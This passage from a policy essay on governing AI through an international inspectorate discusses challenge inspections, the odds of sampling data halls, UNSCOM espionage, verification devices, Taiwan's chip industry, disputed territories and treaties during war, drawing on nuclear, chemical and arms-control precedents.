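Under the draft, a state facing a challenge inspection would have to open the site within 24 hours. During that time, officials could search people as well as vehicles leaving the site, which is stricter than the chemical rule. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

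However, the draft's Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory, so the 24 hours would never start. Other countries could not do this. The two powers would have to rely on routine monitoring at each other's declared sites and on their own intelligence agencies to find anything undeclared.

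The draft would also require a developer to show the treaty's technical body all its code and training data before any run above the lower threshold. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. The inspectors could not take data away, but the technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. A French or Indian developer would in effect show its methods to the governments of its largest competitors.

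Scher and colleagues accept that secrets may leak and consider this better than a race that could end in extinction. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet. A government that thinks extinction unlikely would probably be unwilling to risk the leaks.

### How many halls must inspectors visit?

Suppose a member declares 60 data halls and is secretly breaking the rules in three of them. Inspectors may visit ten, which they choose at random. The chance that they miss all three is

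(50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.57.

The inspectors therefore have about a 43% chance of reaching at least one hall in breach. If they later choose another ten at random from all 60, their chance of missing the breach both times is 0.57 × 0.57, or about 33%, so their chance of reaching it at least once rises to 67%. To get above 90% in a single round, they would have to visit 32 halls, more than half the total.

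These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a breach at a site they inspect. If their instruments detect forbidden training only half the time, the chance of catching it in the first round falls from 43% to about 23%. Better instruments could therefore help as much as a larger quota.

If the member has put the forbidden work in a site that the charter exempts, such as a military data centre, inspectors have no chance of finding it, however many halls they visit. Rivals could therefore gain more by bargaining over exemptions than over the number of visits. One compromise would keep inspectors out of the data centre but let them count the chips that pass through its gate, as the Americans measured railcars at Votkinsk. Inspectors would then know how much computing power was beyond their reach, though not what it was being used for.

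### When inspectors also spy

Governments that refuse inspectors often say the inspectors will spy, and in Iraq this was at least partly true. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. UNSCOM borrowed experts, surveillance flights and equipment from national governments. It needed this help because Iraq was hiding a great deal, including a biological weapons programme whose full extent it did not begin to admit until 1995.

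In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover to listen to Iraqi communications, partly through equipment built into the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' cameras. Richard Butler, the commission's chairman, denied that the commission had spied for any country. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq in December 1998, and their targets included the security units that protected Saddam Hussein. Iraq never let the commission return. The commission's successor employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments.

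Treaties have dealt with this danger partly through rules on who may inspect. Under the chemical convention, nobody from the accusing or the accused country may join the team, although the accuser may send an observer, who can contact the accuser's embassy throughout. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, inspectors were citizens of the rival power. Each side could object to names on the other's list, and the host knew whom to watch. But the inspectors needed only their own government's permission to disclose what they had seen, so these rules did nothing to keep secrets from the rival.

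The INF Treaty was stricter about equipment. The two sides agreed on what inspectors could bring and how they could use it. The host country examined the equipment at the airport each time it arrived, and impounded anything the inspectors did not need for their task. Between visits, the equipment stayed in a store that neither side could open alone. On most visits inspectors could not use cameras themselves, so an escort took each picture with an instant camera and each side kept a print.

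A host would more easily accept a simple current sensor like Kimpson's than a device that reads a data centre's traffic, because simple equipment can be checked quickly, while a computer may contain functions that its examiners never find. Inspectors could also bring several identical devices, let the host choose one to take apart, and then install another.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the cable between a data centre and the outside world that records fingerprints of the traffic. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them, so inspectors could later check the operator's account of what went in and out. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The device is so far only a schematic design, and it would not detect work that stayed inside the building.

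No such device can stop an inspector from remembering what is on a screen. A team from neutral countries would reduce this risk, but few people outside the American and Chinese industries know how to run a frontier training cluster, and some who do have worked for the companies they would inspect. An AI inspectorate would probably have to train many of its own staff, and would need to start long before its first dispute.

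## How can the rules apply in territory that two governments claim?

Inspectors need a government's permission to enter a site, and in some places two governments claim the right to give it. If the inspectors ask the government that controls the territory, the other may protest that they have recognised its rival, but the other government may be unable to get them in. An international AI body would face this problem almost at once, because most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which the People's Republic of China claims but has never governed.

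### Recognising a government by accident

If a charter admits only states, deciding whether to admit an applicant means judging whether it is a state. WAICO is open to any state, but in practice this excludes Taiwan, because China, the host, does not consider it one. Inspections raise the same difficulty, because inspectors need visas, escorts and permission to bring in equipment, and whoever grants these acts as the territory's government.

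Lists of declared sites can also imply recognition of a territorial claim. If Russia opened a large data centre in Crimea, which it annexed from Ukraine in 2014, it would presumably list the centre among its own sites. Ukraine would object if the AI body accepted the list. But if the body removed the site, Russia could keep any amount of computing power there without telling anyone.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare chemical weapons in any place under their "jurisdiction or control". Under a similar rule for AI, Russia would have to declare the data centre because it controls Crimea, and Ukraine could still maintain that Crimea is under its own jurisdiction. This is status-neutral wording, which lets a body work in a territory without saying whose it is.

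Even a place name can favour one side. *Grossi Thanks Russia, Ukraine for Ceasefire to Repair ZNPP Power Supply* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, calls a nuclear plant in south-eastern Ukraine by its Russian name, "Zaporozhye", and puts a Ukrainian version in brackets. An AI body would have to decide how to spell such names, and how to colour the territory on a map, in its first report.

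### Why Taiwan matters most

Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced logic chips that AI needs, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, credits TSMC alone with more than 90% of the most advanced chips. TSMC also has factories abroad, so its share is not quite the same as Taiwan's. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including simpler chips, was 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported by Focus Taiwan.

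The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of his term. Even if they did, the other 60% would have to come from abroad, mostly from Taiwan for some years.

The best place for inspectors to start counting advanced chips is the factory. A few plants make nearly all of these chips, which then go to buyers in many countries, sometimes through middlemen. If inspectors could not enter Taiwan, they would have to start counting after the chips had left the island, and could not be sure they had seen every shipment.

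### How the IAEA kept inspecting Taiwan

The IAEA has inspected Taiwan for more than half a century, mostly without treating it as a state. Taiwan's government, which calls itself the Republic of China, held China's seat at the UN until 25 October 1971, when the General Assembly gave it to the government in Beijing. A safeguards agreement between the IAEA, the Republic of China and the United States entered into force on 6 December, three days before the agency's Board followed the Assembly's decision.

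The United States had supplied Taiwan with nuclear equipment and material since 1955, on condition that American officials could check how Taiwan used them. The agreement, usually known as INFCIRC/158, relies on that right (IAEA, *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement*, 1972). Under section 6, the United States suspends its right to check an item for as long as the IAEA keeps that item on an inventory and inspects it.

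Under Section 7, if the agency cannot do its job, the item drops off the inventory automatically, and the agency may give the United States the information it needs to use its own rights again. So if Beijing had persuaded the Board to stop the inspections, American inspectors could have replaced the international ones. This probably helps explain why Beijing has tolerated the arrangement, along with its obvious interest in keeping Taiwan from getting a bomb.

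IAEA officials also seem to have avoided asking members for a decision. In a secret telegram of March 1972, the Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) reported that the agency's lawyers considered the Taiwan agreements valid unless the Board decided otherwise. The embassy believed that the secretariat had published the text under American pressure and had waited until after a Board meeting so that members would not debate it. It also believed that the secretariat would take a lack of objections as permission to continue inspections. This is one embassy's account of other people's motives, but the inspections did continue.

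The name took longer to change. The IAEA's report for 1976 still referred to "China, Republic of", and the UN Secretary-General added a note that this government had represented China at the UN only until October 1971, according to the United Nations' *Nota del Secretario General*. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds "And Taiwan, China", the name Beijing wants, in a footnote. Under the next footnote, the names in the report imply no opinion on the legal status of any territory, including Taiwan.

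The United States ended diplomatic relations with Taipei in 1979. The two have since dealt through unofficial offices, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. These offices negotiated a new nuclear agreement. President Obama sent it to Congress under the same law as agreements with governments, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 113-86* (2014) shows. It entered into force on 22 June 2014, according to the Taiwanese Nuclear Safety Commission's *Taiwan-U.S*. INFCIRC/158 had defined the American agreement with Taiwan to include any later replacement, so the IAEA apparently did not have to sign anything new.

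Inspectors still visit regularly. *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan*, from Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, records 68 person-days of inspections in the first half of 2025. Inspectors visited one power station on 18 May, the day after Taiwan's last working reactor was shut down there.

But the inspections alone did not keep Taiwan from seeking a bomb. Taiwan worked secretly on one in the 1970s and 1980s, and American pressure ended the work. The most decisive pressure came in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist and CIA informant fled to the United States. The arrangement depended on Taiwan's need for American protection.

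### Membership as a customs territory

Taiwan has a stronger position in the World Trade Organization, where it has been a full member since 1 January 2002. Besides states, the organisation admits any "separate customs territory possessing full autonomy" in its foreign trade. Taiwan meets this condition because its government sets its own tariffs, which nobody disputes. It joined as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, a name that lists the islands its government controls. It can bring cases against other members, including China.

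Beijing accepted this partly because China joined first. In 1992, members of the WTO's predecessor broadly agreed that Taiwan should not enter before China. Ministers approved the two applications a day apart in November 2001, and China became a member three weeks before Taiwan. Arguments over names continued and helped delay Taiwan's entry into the WTO's agreement on government procurement until 2009.

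Taiwan's participation has been less secure where it depends on invitations. It attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, under a president who was on better terms with Beijing. The invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. Taiwan has no role in the Chemical Weapons Convention because only states can join, so the OPCW does not routinely inspect its large chemical industry.

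### What Beijing, Taipei and Washington could accept

Beijing says it already speaks for Taiwan. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the People's Republic replaced the Republic of China in 1949 as the government of the same country, so it "naturally represents the whole China in international relations". By this reasoning, China's membership of an AI body would cover the factories in Taiwan, and inspectors would need Beijing's permission to visit them.

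Taiwan's government answers that the People's Republic has never ruled Taiwan and that the 1971 resolution does not mention the island. It wants to take part in international bodies in its own right. It has put up with names such as "Chinese Taipei" in order to join, but objects to any name that describes Taiwan as part of the People's Republic.

Washington recognises the government in Beijing as the only legal government of China. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, without endorsing it. It has long supported Taiwan's membership of organisations that do not require statehood, and some form of participation in the others. Taipei cannot be certain that this support will last. The Lowy Institute's *Taiwan's two-speed AI economy* mentions Trump's description of the island as a "negotiating chip".

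None of the three has published a position on Taiwan's place in an AI inspectorate, so the following table is a judgement based on how they have behaved elsewhere.

| Formula | Beijing | Taipei | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan joins as a state | Would refuse | Would welcome it | Would probably not insist |
| Taiwan joins as a separate territory, as in trade | Might accept if China joined first | Would accept | Would probably support it |
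| Inspection through an agreement with the United States, as in nuclear safeguards | Tolerates it for uranium, might not for chips | Would probably accept, without a vote | Would probably accept |
| China's membership covers Taiwan | Would prefer it | Would refuse | Would probably refuse |

An AI charter could borrow the trade formula by admitting any territory that runs its own export controls on chips, as Taiwan does. But China itself badly wanted to join the trade organisation in 2001, and it has no similar need to join an AI inspectorate. The nuclear formula requires a smaller concession from Beijing because it gives Taiwan no seat.

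The United States could also supply the legal basis for inspecting chips. It claims authority over many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software. It could suspend some of its own checks on those factories while the AI body counted their output, and resume the checks if the body stopped counting. The two unofficial offices could sign the main agreement and appoint the body as their inspector, so the body would not have to sign a treaty with Taipei.

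Beijing has more reason to object to a count of Taiwan's chips than it had to nuclear inspections there. The inspections restrain only Taiwan, whereas the count would help other governments track how many chips reach China. It would also rely on the American export controls that Xi has criticised. Beijing might still agree if it could learn from the count how many chips American companies were buying.

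The IAEA's lawyers could also argue that the Taiwan agreements were already in force, so Beijing would have had to persuade the Board to end them. A new AI body would need a new agreement, which China could oppose from the start. The body would also have to settle who may inspect. Taiwan would surely refuse to let Chinese citizens into TSMC's factories, and Beijing would resent a rule that let Taipei turn away Chinese inspectors. The simplest answer might be to bar both American and Chinese citizens from the teams that go to Taiwan.

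### Setting the claims aside in Antarctica

Twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The two superpowers recognised none of these claims, but each reserved the right to make its own.

Under Article IV, a government does not give up its claim or accept anyone else's by joining the treaty. Nothing that happens while the treaty is in force can "constitute a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim", and governments may not make new claims or enlarge old ones during that time. A British scientist can therefore work at a station in the area that Argentina claims without strengthening Britain's case.

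This made inspection possible. Article VII lets observers from the treaty's consultative parties (its voting members) enter any area or station at any time. Under Article VIII, only their own government has jurisdiction over them while they do this work. An American observer can therefore inspect a Russian station on land Australia claims without asking Australia for permission.

The Antarctic Treaty has lasted, and Argentina and Britain both stayed in it when they fought in 1982 over the Falkland Islands, which lie outside the treaty area. But Antarctica was an easy case in some respects, because it has no permanent population and nobody was earning much from its land in 1959. Beijing would not agree to freeze its claim to Taiwan, since it wants the island's status to change.

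An AI charter could leave out the freeze and keep only the rule about acts. That rule might read, "No visit, report or payment under this charter supports or weakens any claim to territory." Beijing could then go on claiming Taiwan, but neither Beijing nor Taipei could cite an inspector's visit as evidence for its claim.

### A list of towns in Ukraine

Days after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had to agree on sending monitors to Ukraine. Its 57 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, decide by consensus. Ukraine wanted the monitors to cover Crimea, but Russia would not accept a text that treated Crimea as Ukrainian.

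Diplomats negotiated for three weeks, according to Neukirch's *The Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (2015). In the text they adopted on 21 March, they promised the monitors safe access "throughout Ukraine" without mentioning Crimea or saying where Ukraine ended. Paragraph 6 of the OSCE's English version listed nine places where the monitors would start work, including Kherson, Odessa, Donetsk and Luhansk, with a head office in Kyiv. None of the nine was in Crimea, and any change in deployment needed a new decision, which Russia could block.

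Four governments attached interpretative statements to the OSCE's Decision 1117. Ukraine, the United States and Canada read the mandate as covering all of Ukraine within its recognised borders, and the United States said explicitly that the monitors had a mandate to work in Crimea. Russia declared that the mission's area reflected the new "political and legal realities", in which Crimea and Sevastopol were part of Russia. The OSCE's rules of procedure allow such statements even when they contradict each other.

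The wording let monitors deploy quickly. Neukirch writes that an advance team started work in Kyiv the next morning, and that monitors reached all the listed places within a week. They were in Donetsk and Luhansk before the fighting there became a war, and their local contacts later helped free a team of military inspectors whom an armed group had taken hostage.

But the disagreement remained, and the mandate's list of places favored Russia. When the monitors reported on Crimea that autumn, the Russian foreign ministry's spokesman, Alexander Lukashevich, accused them of breaching their mandate, on the grounds that the mandate named ten Ukrainian cities and no Russian region, according to RIA Novosti's *Crimea Not in OSCE Monitors' Mandate* (2014). The American reading of the mandate was at least as good in law, but it could not get the monitors through a checkpoint, and the mission never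 worked in Crimea.

The mission's mandate also had to be renewed by consensus, and on 31 March 2022, five weeks after launching its full-scale invasion, Russia refused. The British ambassador blamed Moscow for ending the mission (Bush, 2022, *Russia blocks decision on the mandate extension of OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission*). Lukashevich, by then Russia's ambassador, complained that the others had still not properly heard the Russian position (Lukashevich, 2022, *On the mandate and budget of the OSCE Special Monitoring Mission*). Four weeks later, the OSCE announced that it would close the mission and protested against the detention and intimidation of its Ukrainian staff (OSCE, 2022). A court in Russian-held Luhansk later sentenced two of them to 13 years in prison for treason.

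An AI body could use a list of factories in the same way. Its members could agree to inspect three named plants in Hsinchu, a Taiwanese city with many chip factories, and let Beijing and Washington each attach a statement about whose plants they were. The body should avoid needing regular renewal, though, and its local staff would need protection from whichever government might later control the city. It would also need a way to add factories without a new consensus, perhaps by covering any plant that makes chips above a set performance level.

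### Kosovo's footnote

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and Serbia rejected the declaration. The dispute kept Kosovo's government from speaking for itself at many regional meetings. In February 2012 the two governments agreed that Kosovo could attend and sign agreements as "Kosovo*". The asterisk leads to a footnote, which says the name is "without prejudice to positions on status" and is in line with two documents.

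The footnote refers to two documents, which gives each government something to cite at home. Serbia prefers a 1999 Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the territorial integrity of Yugoslavia, the state to which Serbia then belonged. Kosovo prefers a 2010 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which found that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not broken international law.

Officials soon quarrelled over whether a nameplate needed the whole footnote or only the asterisk. Still, the formula was useful beyond the Balkans. The EU signed an association agreement with Kosovo in 2015 under the same name and footnote, although five EU members do not recognise Kosovo.

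A similar footnote for Taiwan would be hard to write, because Beijing would want to cite the 1971 resolution and Taipei has no equally authoritative document to cite. The IAEA's general disclaimer avoids this problem because it cites no documents.

### Two treaties that stuck on Georgia and Moldova

The Treaty on Open Skies, which entered into force in 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph military sites. Flights had to stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any neighbouring state that had not joined, which protected those states from being photographed without their agreement.

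After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised the breakaway Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. Neither was a party to the treaty, so Russia applied the ten-kilometre rule along its borders with them. Most other members regarded the regions as part of Georgia, which was a party. For them, accepting the limit would have looked like accepting that Georgia's border had moved.

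Georgia stopped admitting Russian observation flights in 2012. In 2018, the dispute over a ten-kilometre strip prevented members from agreeing on the yearly allocation of flights, and none took place anywhere in the treaty area that year. The United States cited the flight restriction in that strip among its reasons for leaving in 2020, and Russia left a year later. Both governments had other grievances, so this dispute was probably not the only reason they left. The drafters could have avoided it by fixing the lines on a map in 1992, or by providing that later changes of recognition would not alter the flight rules.

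The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe faced a similar dispute over troops. Signed in 1990, it limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep in Europe. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved by 1999, so the members agreed in Istanbul on a revised treaty that set a limit for each country. It also required a country's consent for foreign troops to stay there.

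At the same meeting, Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Moldova by the end of 2002 and to close two bases in Georgia by mid-2001. NATO's members refused to ratify the revision until Russia had kept these promises. Russia left most of its bases in Georgia but kept troops in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. It also said it had closed its base at Gudauta, in Abkhazia. Georgia could not confirm this because separatists held the area.

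Russia argued that its promises were political and had no legal connection with the revised treaty, which it ratified in 2004. NATO members replied that the treaty's requirement of host consent would mean little if they ignored troops stationed in countries that wanted them to leave. Both arguments have some merit. Only four states ratified the revised treaty. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

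Negotiators tried again in 2010 and 2011, but could not agree on how to describe the territory where foreign troops needed the host's consent. The phrase "internationally recognised borders" would have required Georgia's consent to Russian troops in Abkhazia, which Russia would not accept. The negotiators might have done better to let each side record its own reading, as in the OSCE decision. But that works only if the monitors have something useful to do while the dispute is unresolved, and Georgia and Moldova mainly wanted the troops to leave.

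### Inspectors at Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, in March 2022, and that October Putin placed it under Russian management. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 99 to nine, with 60 abstentions, to demand its return to Ukraine. IAEA staff work every day with the plant's managers, although the agency's own Board has rejected their right to run it. The staff check the nuclear material under Ukraine's safeguards agreement, so the agency did not have to make a new one with Russia.

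Even the route to the plant was politically contested. In June 2022 Energoatom, Ukraine's nuclear company, opposed a visit by the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, saying it would legitimise the occupation. He and his team arrived that September, crossing the front line from Ukrainian-held territory. Replacement staff took the same route over the next two years.

The route grew more dangerous. In December 2024, a drone hit an IAEA vehicle on its way to collect staff, and fighting delayed the next staff rotation for weeks. At the beginning of March 2025, the agency brought the new team in through Russian-held territory for the first time. Ukraine protested, but the previous team got out and the agency stayed at the plant. An AI charter could prepare for this by naming a main route and a reserve route, and by stating that using either would not affect any claim to own the site.

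The Russian managers of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant decide what the IAEA can see there. In July 2023, after Ukraine warned that Russian troops had placed explosives on the roofs of two reactor buildings, the agency asked to inspect them. It got onto the roofs about a month later and found no explosives, but any that had been there could have been removed by then.

Grossi had also looked for rules that both governments could follow without discussing ownership. His earlier idea, a protection zone around the plant, would have required them to agree on where soldiers could stand. On 30 May 2023 he gave the Security Council five simpler principles:

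1. Nobody should attack the plant or use it to launch an attack.
2. Nobody should use it to store heavy weapons or to base soldiers who could attack from it.
3. Nobody should put its outside power supply at risk.
4. Both sides should protect the equipment essential to its safety from attack and sabotage.
5. Nobody should do anything that undermines these principles.

The principles name neither Russia nor Ukraine and do not require anyone to leave. Ukraine's ambassador wanted them to require Russia to withdraw, while Russia's ambassador said his country was already following them. Neither government signed the principles, and the Council did not vote on them. The principles gave IAEA staff at the plant a standard to report against, but no means to enforce it.

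The outside power supply has been the hardest to protect. All six reactors are shut down, but the pumps still need electricity to cool them and the spent fuel. When the power lines fail, the plant depends on diesel generators. Repair crews cannot reach the lines during fighting, so since October 2025 the IAEA has arranged local truces so that crews can repair them.

In August 2026 the Zaporizhzhia plant lost its outside power for more than two weeks. A seventh truce, which let crews clear mines and repair the line, began on 5 September, according to The Straits Times' *Brokered ceasefire comes into effect for repairs at Ukraine’s occupied nuclear plant* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that two days later Grossi told the IAEA Board that both sides had "engaged constructively" with the agency. Each government can make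 its promise to the IAEA, so neither has to recognise the other's authority over the plant.

An eighth truce began on 15 October so that a damaged substation near the plant could be repaired, according to UNN's *A local ceasefire has taken effect near the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*. Elbalad News reported that the crew finished the work while an IAEA team watched, with drones and gunfire close by. But on 25 November the plant again lost its only remaining outside power line, reportedly because of military activity.

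This was the 28th time the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant had lost outside power since the war began, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Ten of the losses came in the first three and a half years of the war and 18 in the next 14 months. Local truces have let crews make repairs but have not stopped the losses. To save diesel, the plant turned off its heating and ran only two generators, which left fuel for more than ten days. On 27 November the IAEA was trying to arrange a ninth truce. It also wanted the two sides to let crews repair a second, larger line so that the plant would no longer depend on one.

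Both governments keep agreeing to these truces partly because an accident could spread radiation over land they both claim. An AI inspectorate would have less to offer the two sides at a disputed data centre. The side holding the centre would gain from using the chips in secret, and the other might prefer them destroyed.

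## What happens to the rules when members go to war?

Grossi had to negotiate the truces at Zaporizhzhia one at a time, after the fighting had started, because the IAEA's Statute has no rules for a war between members. An AI charter could include such rules from the start. If it doesn't, general international law determines which duties still apply, and each side can find support in that law for its own position.

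### Does war end a treaty?

Under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011), an armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. Few lawyers would now agree with the British court that in 1817 called treaties "perishable things" that the first hostile act dissolves. The Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took up the question in 2004 and adopted the articles in 2011, according to Caflisch's *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*. It chose not to presume that treaties continue, because it was concerned that this might not reflect existing law. The articles are not binding, but courts and governments can draw on them.

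Lawyers who apply the articles first look for any wording on war in the treaty itself, and that wording prevails. If there is none, they interpret the rest of the treaty in the usual way, then consider its subject, the number of parties, and the scale and length of the war. An annex lists twelve kinds of treaty that tend to continue at least in part, including border treaties, treaties on the laws of war, and the founding charters of international organisations. The list does not name arms control treaties.

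An AI body would therefore probably survive a war between two members. A member at war would have a better case for suspending a limit on its training runs, particularly if it was defending itself. Article 14 lets a state acting in self-defence suspend a treaty to the extent that compliance would hinder its defence. Under Article 15, an aggressor may not suspend or leave a treaty if it would benefit from doing so. But this depends on the Security Council naming the aggressor, and the Commission accepts that the matter is "in limbo" until then. If the United States and China fought, each would call itself the victim and could veto any resolution naming it the aggressor.

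A government can also avoid these arguments by leaving. Under Article X of the NPT, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The member judges for itself whether this has happened, as it does under a similar clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member leaving the NPT must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain the events. The INF Treaty required six months' notice.

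Notice gives the other members time to change the government's mind or prepare for its departure. North Korea showed how a state can use up the notice period in advance. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended the decision one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. A three-month notice period may also be too short for AI. A large training run can take about that long, and a government could assemble the chips and data during the notice period, then start a forbidden run the day its withdrawal took effect.

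The 1997 Ottawa convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, is stricter. Withdrawal takes six months, but a state that is at war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 while they were at peace. Ukraine could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention, and several other members objected. The Commission's commentary supports the objectors, since the right to suspend a treaty in self-defence does not override provisions designed to apply in war. A clause like this keeps members from leaving during a war, but it gives members that fear one a reason to leave beforehand.

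### May a member attack the sites that inspectors visit?

On 31 December 1988, after fighting three wars, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Neither may damage such a site, directly or indirectly, or encourage anyone else to do so. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores holding significant quantities of radioactive material. It did not create an organisation or provide for inspectors.

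India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear installations every 1 January. According to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the handovers take place at the same time in Islamabad and New Delhi, so neither side has to go first. The 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). Each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. India has also proposed protecting civilian and economic targets, but Pakistan has always refused.

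In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days and struck each other's air bases. Rumours spread that Indian missiles had hit the Kirana Hills, a Pakistani range long associated with the country's nuclear programme. India's air force denied it, and the IAEA said it knew of no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. Less than eight months later, the two countries again exchanged their lists of nuclear installations, although relations remained frozen, according to RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026).

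This record is encouraging, but it is hard to say how much the agreement contributed. The fighting lasted only four days, and each government also had reason to fear nuclear retaliation and fallout that could drift back across the border. The agreement does at least make it hard for either air force to claim it did not know what a listed building was.

No such agreement protected Iran's nuclear plants, even though the IAEA was inspecting them. On 12 June 2025, the day the agency's Board found Iran in breach, Iran declared a new enrichment site at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but Israel, an IAEA member, attacked Iran that morning. The United States, also a member, joined the bombing nine days later.

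In early July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September 2025, Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections, but Iran declared that agreement void in November, after the Board demanded more information. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a new war with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They have since bombed the nuclear sites again.

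Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but none of the bombed sites. That month, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA proposed that Iran restore access in small technical steps. Two days later, a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused to open the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. He said the agency probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

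The IAEA last estimated Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025. That could be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi said on 18 November 2026 that the agency had been unable to track the stockpile for about 18 months and could not confirm that Iran's programme was peaceful. This means that nobody outside Iran can check whether Iran has moved the uranium to a weapons programme, but it is not evidence that Iran has done so.

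Supporters of the strikes can point out that inspections had not stopped Iran from accumulating this uranium, and that Grossi has seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged plants. The bombing may well have delayed Iran. But other governments now know less about the material that worries them most, and Iran has a new argument for keeping inspectors out. Gharibabadi's suspicion is self-serving, but a report on which halls are still standing would interest an air force that might strike again. Any state asked to open its data centres to an AI inspectorate will have noticed this risk.

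### Does the body keep working, and with whom?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's member states suspended Russia's observer status. Russia had never been a member and took part through a cooperation agreement, which CERN's council decided not to renew when it expired on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access, though Russians working for institutes elsewhere could stay. CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow, despite Ukraine's objections.

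CERN's research continued without the Russian institutes, though it lost some money and expertise. Its members could show disapproval of Russia because they did not need anything that only the Russian government could provide.

The OPCW did need something from Syria. In August 2013, two and a half years into the Syrian civil war, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, and Russia persuaded President Assad to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up his chemical weapons. Inspectors arrived on 1 October and had to cross front lines to reach some sites. By the end of the month they had visited 21 of the 23 sites Syria had declared, and Syria had wrecked its equipment for making and filling the weapons.

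The two remaining sites were too dangerous to visit. For one, near Aleppo, the inspectors gave Syrian personnel sealed cameras and told them what to film. The inspectors could then verify where and when the pictures were taken. An AI inspectorate could use the same method to count chips in a data centre under fire.

The last of Syria's roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, during the war. Syria gave them up because the United States and Russia both wanted it to and Assad feared an attack. The disarmament was incomplete, since Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. But if the OPCW had ended cooperation with Assad's government, as CERN later did with Russia, most of those chemicals would have stayed in a country that was falling apart.

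This suggests that an AI body should separate members' benefits from their obligations. If a member starts a war, the body could deny it shared chips, research money and seats on the council, but still expect it to report incidents and admit inspectors. The member may refuse to meet those obligations once it has lost the benefits. But enemies can stay in the same organisation for years. Iranian and Iraqi diplomats sat next to each other at the UN throughout their countries' war in the 1980s, and Russia and Ukraine both still belong to the IAEA.

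### May members use force to enforce the rules?

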